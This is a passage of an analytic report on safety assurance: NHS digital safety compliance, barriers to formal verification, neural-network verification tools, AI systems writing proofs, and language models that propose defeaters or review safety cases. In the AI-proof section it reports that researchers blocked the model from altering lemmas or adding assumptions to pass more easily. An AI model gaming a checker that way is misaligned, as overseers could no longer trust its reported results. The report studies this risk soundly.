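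For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 204 replied and 178 said how many digital products they used. Together they reported 14,747 deployments, with a product used by ten hospitals counted ten times.

| Documented safety cases | Share of deployments |
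|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and user's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| User's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack any documented assurance, a figure extrapolated from the 5,982 that organisations reported.

The results cover all kinds of health software, without separate figures for AI. They measure a more basic omission than a missing confidence assessment, because an organisation without a safety case has no argument to assess. Some of the products without assurance may not need it, since NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that not every digital product needs formal assurance. But the count may also have missed many products that do need it. Some hospital trusts reported only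 three products and others more than 1,000, and one organisation counted only its "five core" record systems.

The 17.3% could overstate the amount of useful work, because the researchers did not examine the quality of the safety cases. They describe cases that were lightly edited templates, were not updated after the software changed, or were copied from another organisation without being adapted to local conditions. A hospital with such a document would still count as compliant.

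The organisations gave several reasons for the missing work. One did not ask suppliers for a safety case when it bought software. Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when somebody changed them. A third had started its safety process in 2022, ten years after the law that underpins the standards. A follow-up analysis, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), found that hospital trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. The average trust in the original study reported 107 deployments, which would be about 80 for each full-time officer. Their capacity was probably lower than this suggests, because most did the work alongside another job.

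Lack of knowledge was another cause, and some of the evidence for this concerns AI. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write that many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations for digital tools, a problem that came to light through a letter about AI software that listens to consultations. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) conducted interviews in 2019 with 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an AI-controlled drug pump. They concluded that developers needed to know more about existing safety standards.

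Thirteen organisations, including one with 50 deployments, reported full compliance. The study does not show whether they had more staff, better records or a narrower idea of what to count.

### Mandatory assessment and box-ticking

The NHS standards were weaker than they looked, so the figures may not show that mandatory rules fail. Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that organisations currently have a duty only to "have regard to" them, and no central body routinely checked compliance. Newer laws allow future versions to carry a duty to comply, which can extend to software suppliers. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page, a consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

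In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health organisations and safety officers. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory. Participants also called for clearer consequences for ignoring the standards and widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products. Matching requirements to risk would let a hospital spend more of its safety officer's time on an AI diagnostic tool and less on appointment software.

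NHS England has meanwhile simplified a related form that suppliers complete before selling software to the NHS. The new version has 25% fewer questions, according to NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance*, partly because suppliers already had to give the same information elsewhere. Removing duplicate questions leaves people more time for safety work. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the safety officer named on the form also no longer has to complete NHS Digital's training. This change is more doubtful, because Oskrochi and colleagues thought that the usual 9 to 12 hours of instruction was already too little.

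The Nimrod case shows the limits of making a document compulsory. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol for an AI project in the ambulance service, distinguishes two ways to argue for safety. Makers can argue from compliance, on the assumption that a product is safe if they followed the required standards, or they can make a risk-based argument, which requires showing that they understood the relevant risks and dealt with them. In a presentation on the CERN case, Critical Systems Labs (2024) similarly separates arguments based on how a design controls risk from arguments based on compliance. A rule tends to produce documents when inspectors enforce it by looking for the right ones, which is a quick way to check compliance.

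A mandatory confidence score would have the same weakness. In the earlier Bayesian example, a team could raise belief in claim A from 0.77 to 0.86 by halving two weights, without running another test. If a regulator set the pass mark at 0.85, a team under pressure would have an obvious way to reach it, and the regulator would struggle to prove the new weights wrong.

A requirement to search for defeaters would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if assessors also did some searching themselves. They could trace a few claims to the evidence and ask staff for examples of process failures. Teams could still record easy doubts and leave out embarrassing ones. QNX's experience suggests one way to encourage honesty. Its concession requests allowed it to disclose a fault along with a plan and schedule for repairing it. If every admitted fault instead led to immediate refusal, engineers would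 have good reason to stop recording faults.

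## Why engineers avoid formal verification

Every numerical confidence method depends on someone's judgement of how much a piece of evidence is worth. Formal verification needs less of that judgement, because a computer checks each step of a proof that the software meets its specification. Yet verified software remains the exception, which Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) attribute in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* to the effort of writing proofs by hand. AI systems sharply reduced that effort in 2026, so the other barriers now matter more.

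### From specification to proof

Suppose the carmaker wants to verify the software that turns the network's reports into brake commands. The team first writes a specification, such as "whenever the network reports a pedestrian within stopping distance, the software issues a brake command within 50 milliseconds". Someone must decide whether a report lasting one video frame counts, and whether the stopping distance is for dry or wet roads. These decisions require knowledge of braking, and a bad decision leads to a valid proof of the wrong property.

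The team then models the system by describing, in the proof tool's language, what the program does and what the team assumes about the compiler, the processor and the connection to the brakes. Next, an expert breaks the specification into smaller statements, called lemmas, and proves each one in steps that the computer checks. One lemma might be that the queue of incoming reports never overflows. Whenever a change to the program breaks the proof, someone has to repair it.

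The seL4 kernel shows how much work formal verification can take. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and the processor. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with a proof of 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years in total. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts the proof effort alone at about 20 person-years.

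A second project would not have to repeat all of that work. Only about twelve person-years went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools and proof libraries that others can reuse. At the same rate, verifying 2,000 lines of braking software would take about three person-years. Simple code might need much less, but even one person-year would be more than twice the 92 working days that the whole CERN assurance case took.

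The original seL4 proof also left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of boot code. The researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program. Meanwhile, the kernel kept changing, and Zhang and colleagues note that each change can require new proofs as well as repairs to old ones.

### What engineers say about the barriers

The US Air Force's research laboratory funded a survey of barriers in aerospace, which Davis (2013) presented in *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*. The researchers surveyed 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The published version, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, lists the top three categories of barrier as education, tools and the industrial environment, which covers personnel changes, contracts and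 schedules. The researchers chose people and organisations with a known interest or experience in formal methods, although some of the people had never used them, so the survey probably under-represents engineers who see no point in formal methods.

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) reports a survey with 216 responses from practitioners and academics. It defines formal methods broadly, so the results also cover more automatic techniques such as model checking, in which a computer searches a model's possible states for violations. Respondents intended to use formal methods more in future but found them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main challenges. The results closely match those of a 1993 survey with 111 responses, so decades of work on better tools had not removed the main complaints.

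*The expert survey on formal method* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to 130 experts. Specialists know the weaknesses of the tools well, but they can only report second-hand why other engineers avoid the tools. The paper also lists education, tools and the industrial environment as barriers in aerospace, but it takes this list from the earlier survey and so does not independently confirm it.

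The table compares the surveys of formal verification with Diemert and colleagues' 19 interviews about confidence assessment.

| Barrier | Formal verification | Confidence assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Top three in aerospace; a main challenge for Gleirscher and Marmsoler | 12 participants |
| Tools | Top three in aerospace | 2 or fewer |
| Effort and cost | Hard to use and to scale up | 13 participants |
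| Management and schedules | Top three in aerospace | Poor safety culture: 7; project plans: 2 or fewer |
| Fit with certification | Outside the top three in aerospace | Assessment not required: 2 or fewer |
| Trust in the result | Not among the main challenges | Interpreting results: 10; doubt about the assessment: 9 |

Training and effort are barriers to both formal verification and confidence assessment. Tools matter much more for formal verification, because nobody can check a 200,000-line proof by hand. Trust in the result is mainly a problem for confidence assessment, since a proof about braking software either passes the checker or fails, although a regulator can still question the specification.

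Managers also lack evidence that either activity is worth its cost. Gleirscher and Marmsoler describe the evidence for formal methods as scarce and largely anecdotal. Creating and publishing better evidence was one of the three main remedies in the aerospace survey.

### What a proof about the pedestrian detector would establish

The braking software follows rules that people wrote, but the neural network does not. The property that researchers study most in networks is local robustness, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Take an image *x*₀ that the network classifies correctly. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if it gives the same answer for every image *x* that satisfies

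|*x* − *x*₀| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value.

Suppose *x*₀ is a photograph of a woman crossing the road, and *ε* is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A small image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 colour values, each of which can stay the same or move one step up or down. The proof covers up to 3⁸¹¹² images, or about 10³⁸⁷⁰, far more than anyone could test. But they all show the same woman in the same place and light, so the network could still miss her if she stood a metre further left or opened an umbrella.

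Tools handle so many images by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer calculates their sum and difference, and the next adds those two results. The output is 2*x*₁, so it never exceeds 2 and would meet a specification that allows at most 3. But the simplest method, interval bound propagation, treats the sum and difference as separate ranges from −2 to 2. This gives an upper bound of 4, so the method can't prove that the output meets the specification.

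The tool can still complete the proof by halving the range of each input. This gives four cases, and the same method finds a maximum of 3 or less in each. Halving the range of every colour value in the small photograph would produce 2⁸¹¹² cases. Better methods track how values depend on each other and split only where it helps. Even so, the problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation function, so a tool that always reaches an answer may need exponentially many steps in the worst case. Memory is also a limit, since a single layer with about a billion weights takes up roughly 4 gigabytes before the tool starts its own calculations.

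None of these methods helps prove that the detector recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write that claim as a formula. If the team used a second network to label the images, the proof would show only that the two networks agree.

Some researchers replace the missing formula with an image generator. In one test set, a network generates pictures of a vehicle from a chosen distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A verification tool then tries to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every picture within a small range of those five inputs. A carmaker could do the same with pedestrians, and the proof would cover changes that matter more than pixel brightness. The safety case would then need evidence that the generated pedestrians resemble those on real roads, and an assessor already has the same doubt about the test images.

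### The size of networks that tools can verify

Each year, researchers run their verification tools on a shared set of networks and properties. The table shows some results for the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). "Disproved" means the tool found an input that violates the property.

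| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGGNet16, for larger images | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled all 18 properties of the largest network, but some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer and 100-class tests and had removed many easy cases from them, so those success rates are lower than a tool would achieve on ordinary images. The two transformers also classify only about 60% of normal test images correctly, and proving robustness does not improve their accuracy.

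The collision-avoidance networks are the closest to traditional software. Each has only five inputs, which describe the states of the aircraft, so engineers could write meaningful properties about whole ranges of situations. Some proofs of these properties originally took days or never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

One test, which resembled the pedestrian example, used a much-reduced version of the YOLO object detector on images of 52 × 52 pixels. A property held if at least one of the detector's boxes still found the object under any small change to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72 such properties. Another test covered camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera shakes on a moving car.

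A year later, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists VGGNet16 as the largest network, and the transformers for small images are the same size as before. Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) describes tests on a 105.8-million-parameter model that plans logistics for Airbus. With changes of up to 5% in the problem data, the method verified four of ten sampled problems, at an average of 2.6 seconds per problem.

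A carmaker would also have to check the tools. The 2025 competition included 50 deliberately false properties. CORA reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12. The organisers also found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the hardware rounded numbers differently. A proof about the network as a mathematical function may therefore not hold exactly when the network runs on the car's chip. One of the organisers' long-term goals is for each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do for ordinary software.

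### AI systems that write proofs

In 2026, AI systems wrote long computer-checked proofs in mathematics and made similar progress with software. Kan and colleagues removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a library for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They gave the lemmas one by one to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, with up to 30 retries for each. It proved all 4,257 in about 380 hours, 79% of them at the first attempt. A hard lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days. Even at an average of one hour each, proving all of them would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

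The model may have seen the original Iris proofs in training. Kan and colleagues reply that the new proofs differ from the originals, except in trivial one-line cases. The model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof language, although experts had already proved related results in the original language.

A greater limitation is that the experiment began after people had written every definition and lemma and arranged them in a workable order. In a new project, an expert may find halfway through a proof that a lemma is false or that the specification is impossible to meet. Kan and colleagues also had to block any attempt that left a gap, added an assumption or altered a lemma, because the model could otherwise have finished by proving something easier.

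*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) comes closer to a new project. Its authors used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to prove from scratch that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. They gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the proof. The theorem covers only programs that eventually stop. Braking software usually runs in a loop until the driver switches off the car, so a carmaker would have to recognize that the theorem doesn't apply and get a different one proved.

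Results on seL4 are weaker so far. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem that experts prove in three steps but language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of error messages. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% in the best earlier study, which used GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. Neither study used the method that succeeded on Iris, so their results may reflect the models and the number of retries more than seL4 itself.

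Zhang and colleagues chose a small model because companies with security or cost constraints often need to run models on their own computers. Such companies may save less. In the Iris study, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in a test with short proofs, but often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines.

AI also reduces the work of building the tools. A two-person team used Claude Code to build vibecheck, which placed second in the 2026 neural-network competition, in two months. This helps with a leading barrier from the aerospace survey, though someone still has to test the tool itself.

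### How far cheaper proof can reach

Kan and colleagues expect that automating these proofs will let verified software spread to everyday engineering. The strongest reason to agree is that proof now takes little effort where it used to take up experts' time. A team whose specification stays the same could ask an agent to repair the proof after every change to the program, so monthly releases would no longer require months of specialist work. Companies also have a new reason to want proofs, because AI is writing more of their code and fewer engineers understand it in detail. A reviewer can read a one-page specification more easily than thousands of lines of code.

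If AI agents wrote the proofs, engineers would need less training, but they would still need to read a formal specification well enough to notice, for example, that it ignores wet roads. Gleirscher and Marmsoler also cite the observation that requirements keep changing even in critical projects. An agent can repair a proof overnight after such a change, but the carmaker still has to decide how early the car should brake.

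One reason to expect little from proof is that it can support only some of the claims in a safety case. In the pedestrian example, a team could verify the braking software and the logic that warns the driver, but the evidence for detection would still come from images and track trials. Suppose the system fails to brake for 20 of every 10,000 pedestrians in its path, 19 times because the network missed the pedestrian and once because of a fault in the braking software. If the team proved the braking software correct, 19 of the 20 failures would remain.

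Proof will therefore probably become routine for software whose purpose people can write down, and help much less with systems that depend on learned perception. Railway signalling belongs mostly to the first group, because its software follows explicit rules about which trains may enter which section of track. A carmaker could move more of its system into that group by adding a rule to brake for any radar obstacle within stopping distance, whatever the network's output, because engineers could specify and verify that rule. But the car might then brake for a metal drain cover, which would weaken claim B, that the car does not brake when no pedestrian is there.

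## Experiments with tools and language models that reduce the work

A proof checker rejects a faulty proof written by a language model, but a person has to judge the doubts a model raises about a safety case, or its review of one, because no program can check them. Tools that reduce one task in confidence assessment therefore tend to create another. The table lists both tasks for the remedies that researchers have tried. None of the studies measured how much time engineers saved.

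| Remedy | Work it could remove | Work it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that propose defeaters | Part of the search for doubts | Sorting the suggestions and answering the good ones |
| Classifiers that rate defeaters | Part of the sorting | Rating examples for training and checking the classifier |
| Language models that review safety cases | Part of the first reading | Checking each reported fault and looking for missed ones |
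| Standard forms for defeaters | Reconstructing old decisions | Filling in the forms and keeping them current |
| Reusable templates | Designing the argument | Adapting the template and finding the evidence |
| Confidence updates from operating data | Some repeated assessment | Building monitors, choosing thresholds and investigating alarms |

### Language models that propose defeaters

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) presents AI-EA, a method in which a language model suggests defeaters and engineers decide which to keep. The engineers give the model a fragment of the argument and some background on the system. Each defeater it returns has three parts: what may be wrong, where in the argument the problem lies, and why it matters. Viger intends the method to support the manual search for defeaters, not to replace it.

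In one test, three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written about CERN's machine protection system and an adaptive cruise control with a machine-learning component. About 52% gave concrete information in all three parts. About 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. The remaining 43% were vague or incomplete in at least one part, so an engineer would have to work out what they might mean.

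In a second test, eight practitioners used AI-EA while developing safety cases. They read roughly three generated defeaters for each one they added to their cases (about 32%). People alone found about 23% of the defeaters, and the model alone found about 30%. If both figures are shares of the same total, people and the model both found the other 47%, and about three in five of the model's defeaters were ones the practitioners had also found. The practitioners considered the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass, an order that also keeps the model's list from influencing their search.

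Reading the defeaters probably takes much less time than answering them. Suppose engineers spent two minutes on each of the 171 defeaters, about six hours in total, and kept 32% of them, leaving 55 doubts to answer. The CERN case took nearly an hour and a half per element, so if each answer added one element, answering them all would take about 80 hours. That work is worthwhile if the doubts are real, but a manager who buys the tool to shorten the project may be disappointed.

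Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless in this task because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence, and at worst makes the team too cautious. This is true of a single defeater, but a team with one week for the work could spend it dismissing weak doubts and never reach a serious one. The team could also become falsely confident if it treats a long list from the model as proof that its search was complete, since the method still has no rule for when to stop searching.

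Several of Viger's collaborators work at Critical Systems Labs, which has since built the feature into Socrates, its tool for developing assurance cases. But Viger's team has published all 171 defeaters with their ratings, so other researchers can check the results.

### Whether people agree on a good defeater

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used those published ratings in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* to check how closely two of the reviewers agreed. The paper counts 172 defeaters, 75 about the cruise control and 97 about CERN. The reviewers gave each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater was the objection that nobody had analysed the internal workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system, so engineers might not foresee how it could fail. It received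 2 for "why" but 0 for "where" because it did not identify a claim.

Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. But both gave a 2 to most defeaters, so they would have agreed on about 57% even if each had assigned scores at random in the same proportions. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or −0.024 using unrounded values.

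| System | What is wrong | Where | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| CERN machine protection | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

Kappa can understate agreement when nearly every score is the same, and 56% agreement is not a complete failure. But the reviewers agreed least on why a doubt matters, which is what an engineer most needs to know when deciding whether to work on it for a day. Other reviewers might have called a different set of defeaters concrete, so AI-EA's figure of 52% is uncertain.

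Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to give the "what" and "why" scores automatically. They used BERT, a much older and smaller language model than GPT-4, to turn each defeater into numbers, and added measures of how closely its wording matched the relevant part of the argument. They trained the classifiers almost entirely on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored the same way, 32 for the cruise control and 42 for CERN, and tested the classifiers on defeaters whose scores the reviewers disagreed on.

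They report an average F1 score of 0.84 for the best combination of classifiers. F1 combines two measures, which are easiest to follow for a single score, such as 2. Precision is the share of the classifier's 2s that are correct, and recall is the share of the true 2s that the classifier finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, F1 is 0.85 when precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.90. Rohlinger and colleagues calculated F1 for each possible score and averaged the results, weighting each by how often that score occurred.

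When the experts disagree, it is unclear which score is correct, and the 0.84 appears to be based on counting a match with either reviewer. Neither reviewer gave any 0s for "what" or "why" among the disputed defeaters, so whenever they disagreed, one had chosen 1 and the other 2. A classifier that answered 1 or 2 in those cases was certain to match one of them. The next table compares this lenient result with the same classifier's results against each reviewer separately. The last column gives the lenient result for the simplest classifier in the study.

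| Part of the defeater | Best classifier, either reviewer | First reviewer only | Second reviewer only | Simplest classifier, either reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, what | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Cruise control, why | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| CERN, what | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| CERN, why | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The simplest classifier averages 0.83, almost the same as the best one's 0.84. Its published precision and recall match those of a program that gives every defeater a 2. The best classifier chose 2 for 92% of the scores, so its 0.84 is very weak evidence that it can distinguish good defeaters from poor ones.

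Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier improved agreement by about 40%. For the "why" part of the disputed cruise control defeaters, kappa was −0.50 between the two reviewers, and −0.09 and 0.10 between the classifier and each reviewer. The researchers had selected these cases because the reviewers disagreed, which pushes kappa below zero. Random scores would also have looked like an improvement, because their kappa with each reviewer would have been about zero.

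A classifier trained on agreed cases can apply the same standard every time, which would help a team sort hundreds of suggested defeaters. It can't show which expert is right about a disputed one, because its training data include only cases on which experts agreed. Researchers could get better evidence by recording what happened to each defeater, for instance whether it led to a new test or a design change. A classifier trained on those records would predict these outcomes, which engineers care about.

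### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also review a finished argument. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on four assurance cases. The cases came from a small collection that included a lane management system, an infusion pump and the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts where other road users will go. The models applied four criteria from the guidance for Goal Structuring Notation:

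- Can a reader follow how the evidence connects to the top claim?
- Is the structure correct, with no circular arguments or claims without support?
- Is everything stated completely and clearly enough to understand?
- Is the argument convincing, or can someone find defeaters?

Each model reviewed every case against every criterion five times, with three kinds of instructions, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher rated them all from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the average ratings when the instructions included step-by-step guidance and a worked example.

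| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models were much better at explaining their objections than at raising useful ones. This is a problem in a reviewer's assistant because a poor objection takes longer to dismiss when it comes with a detailed explanation. Without the step-by-step guidance, the reviews were vaguer and even less useful.

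Yu and colleagues could not calculate error rates, because no public set of safety cases comes with a complete list of its faults. Their examples show that the models missed some faults and reported others that did not exist. In the infusion pump case, two claims shared the label G3. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that one of them, about giving too much of a drug, had no evidence. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although the second had plenty. The models reliably found at least half of the duplicate labels but not all of them, and they sometimes overlooked claims that were marked as unfinished. An ordinary program could find every duplicate label and marked claim in a second, so a team would do better to use the language model only for questions about meaning.

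On those questions, the models lacked information. They often raised objections about documents that the safety case mentioned but they had not received. An engineer with the documents would find such objections useless. A team could also supply the test reports, but the model would then have to judge the evidence. This study did not test that task, which is probably the most time-consuming part of confidence assessment.

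The models also graded the safety cases. Their average grades were similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but they rarely agreed about a particular case. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was between −0.16 and 0.15. If a team asked only one of these models for a grade, the result would therefore depend more on which model it chose than on the safety case.

Models much stronger than these four and GPT-4 have since appeared. Claude Opus 4.7 proved thousands of difficult lemmas in the study described earlier, so a current model would probably not lose track of two claims with the same label. The cases were also small, with 24 to 76 elements, whereas Diemert and Weber's typical argument has about 357. The published results are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, and could understate or overstate it. Even with better models, researchers would still lack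 an answer key. They could create one by planting known faults in good safety cases, as the organisers of the neural-network verification competition did with false properties, and then count how many each model finds.

### Deferring to the tool and sharing its blind spots

Viger gives an invented example in which an engineer asks a model whether a car's automated braking is safe at night. The model replies that infrared sensors make it safe. One engineer accepts this answer, while another notices that the car has no infrared sensors. Yu and colleagues list this kind of over-reliance among the risks of automated review, along with the extra work of filtering the models' output.

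None of these studies measured how often safety engineers accept a wrong answer, but research outside safety engineering gives some reason for concern. MIT's *Validating LLM Output?* summarises a finding that generative AI puts more rhetorical pressure on users who question its output. If models behave the same way with safety cases, an engineer who challenges a review may get a more persuasive defence of it instead of a correction. Asking the model for defeaters reduces this risk because the engineer then has to answer a question rather than accept a verdict.

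Another risk is using the same model to write and review a safety case. Suppose a model drafts the argument for the pedestrian detector and omits people in wheelchairs. If its training caused the omission, it will probably omit them from its list of defeaters too, and the review won't show the team the gap. The simulated expert panels described earlier varied less between roles played by one model than between models, which suggests that asking the same model to act as a critic adds little independence.

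People wrote all the safety cases in the AI-EA tests and in Yu and colleagues' study, so neither tested this arrangement. Yu and colleagues found that all four models had broadly similar weaknesses, including missing duplicates and unfinished claims. Using a second company's model as the reviewer may therefore help less than it seems. An experiment with planted faults could also measure this, by checking whether a second model finds the faults the first one missed.

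### Standard forms and templates

Other tools organise the work without judging the argument. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for each defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, identified 16 things that teams ought to record, and arranged them under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The form records, for example, who raised the doubt, what expertise they have, what would trigger it, how the team responded and what risk remains.

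Their first worked example concerns a small drone that uses radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety case included the assumption that combining these sensors made detection more reliable. According to the card, the sensors can disagree in glare or partial cloud, and the drone may then switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. A short defeater such as "unless the sensors disagree" would leave out most of this detail. Gohar and colleagues found several published defeaters that amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

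A complete form can still contain mistakes that only a critical reader would notice. The card lists the doubt as affecting claim C3.2, but the accompanying text links it to claim G1.2. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the description also lists radar clutter as a cause, which the remedy would not affect.

The form also takes time to fill in. It has 17 fields apart from basic details such as the date and version, so a team with 105 defeaters, as in the CERN case, would have 1,785 fields to complete. At 15 minutes per form, this would take about 26 hours, nearly twice Diemert and Weber's estimate for the whole Bayesian network assessment. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that complete records need significant time, and they leave user studies to future work. They suggest starting with systems that change and whose developers and maintainers are different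 people. This is sensible because the maintainers would otherwise have to guess why someone had dismissed a doubt.

They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records easy doubts and leaves out damaging ones to make the case look strong. Cards may make this harder to hide, since teams use them to record the reasons behind each decision, but a doubt that nobody wrote down has no card for a reviewer to inspect.

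Templates are meant to save work earlier, when the team designs its argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and developed four reusable patterns in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The patterns cover risks that developers discover through testing, comparisons with an existing system when nobody knows the right answers, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on numerical thresholds.

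Lee and colleagues tried the comparison pattern on a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Normally two people score each bid, but in the trial GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between the reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. They conclude that the organisation can safely adopt the system.

The template gave Lee and colleagues a clear claim and a list of evidence to collect, but it did not prevent a weak argument. A difference of 0.2 percentage points corresponds to less than one bid in 200. The pattern requires the difference between the old and new processes to stay within a set margin, but the trial compared the 2.8% itself with a limit of 5%. Consistency is also a poor substitute for fairness, because an AI that shared the human reviewer's prejudice against small suppliers would agree with that reviewer very often. An assessor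 would still have to find these problems. The trial shows that someone can fill in the template, but they did not compare the effort with that of writing a safety case from scratch.

### Reassessment after a change

A team that retrains its model every month would benefit most from a tool that reduces repeated assessment. Viger describes an attempt to use a language model for this. An engineer describes a change, and the model lists the parts of the safety case it affects, with reasons. This could help the many companies that keep no record of which claims depend on which parts of the product. So far, the method works for tightly constrained changes, such as replacing one standard argument with another or correcting wording. In 2025, Viger was still testing it on a wider range of changes. Omissions would be the dangerous errors, because an engineer can quickly dismiss an irrelevant part of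 the safety case but may never look at one missing from the list.

Lee and colleagues' pattern for changing systems starts from the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The evidence for this includes a controlled update process, safety indicators within preset limits, and a comparison that finds no statistically significant decline from the previous version. This comparison could be far too lenient for the pedestrian detector. If version 1 missed 2 of 100 pedestrians and version 2 missed 6, the miss rate would have tripled, but the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Small declines could also add up over twelve monthly releases if the team compared each version only with the one before. A fixed baseline and a maximum acceptable decline, as in the comparison pattern, would avoid both problems.

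The cone-detector monitor described earlier, from *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, updates confidence while the car is driving. It adds each group of ten frames to the existing evidence, then moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty for any failures.

The penalty lowers belief far more than simply adding the new results to the old ones. Suppose the detector fails on 2 of 10 frames. Adding these results to the original 2,334 cones found and 106 missed lowers belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The ten frames alone give a disbelief of 2/12, or about 0.17. If the penalty moves the same proportion of belief to disbelief, belief falls to about 0.80. The detector would then need roughly 7,500 frames without a failure to get back to 0.95. Belief would recover faster if the starting uncertainty were higher, so the engineers' manual judgement of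 uncertainty before release also affects how belief changes on the road.

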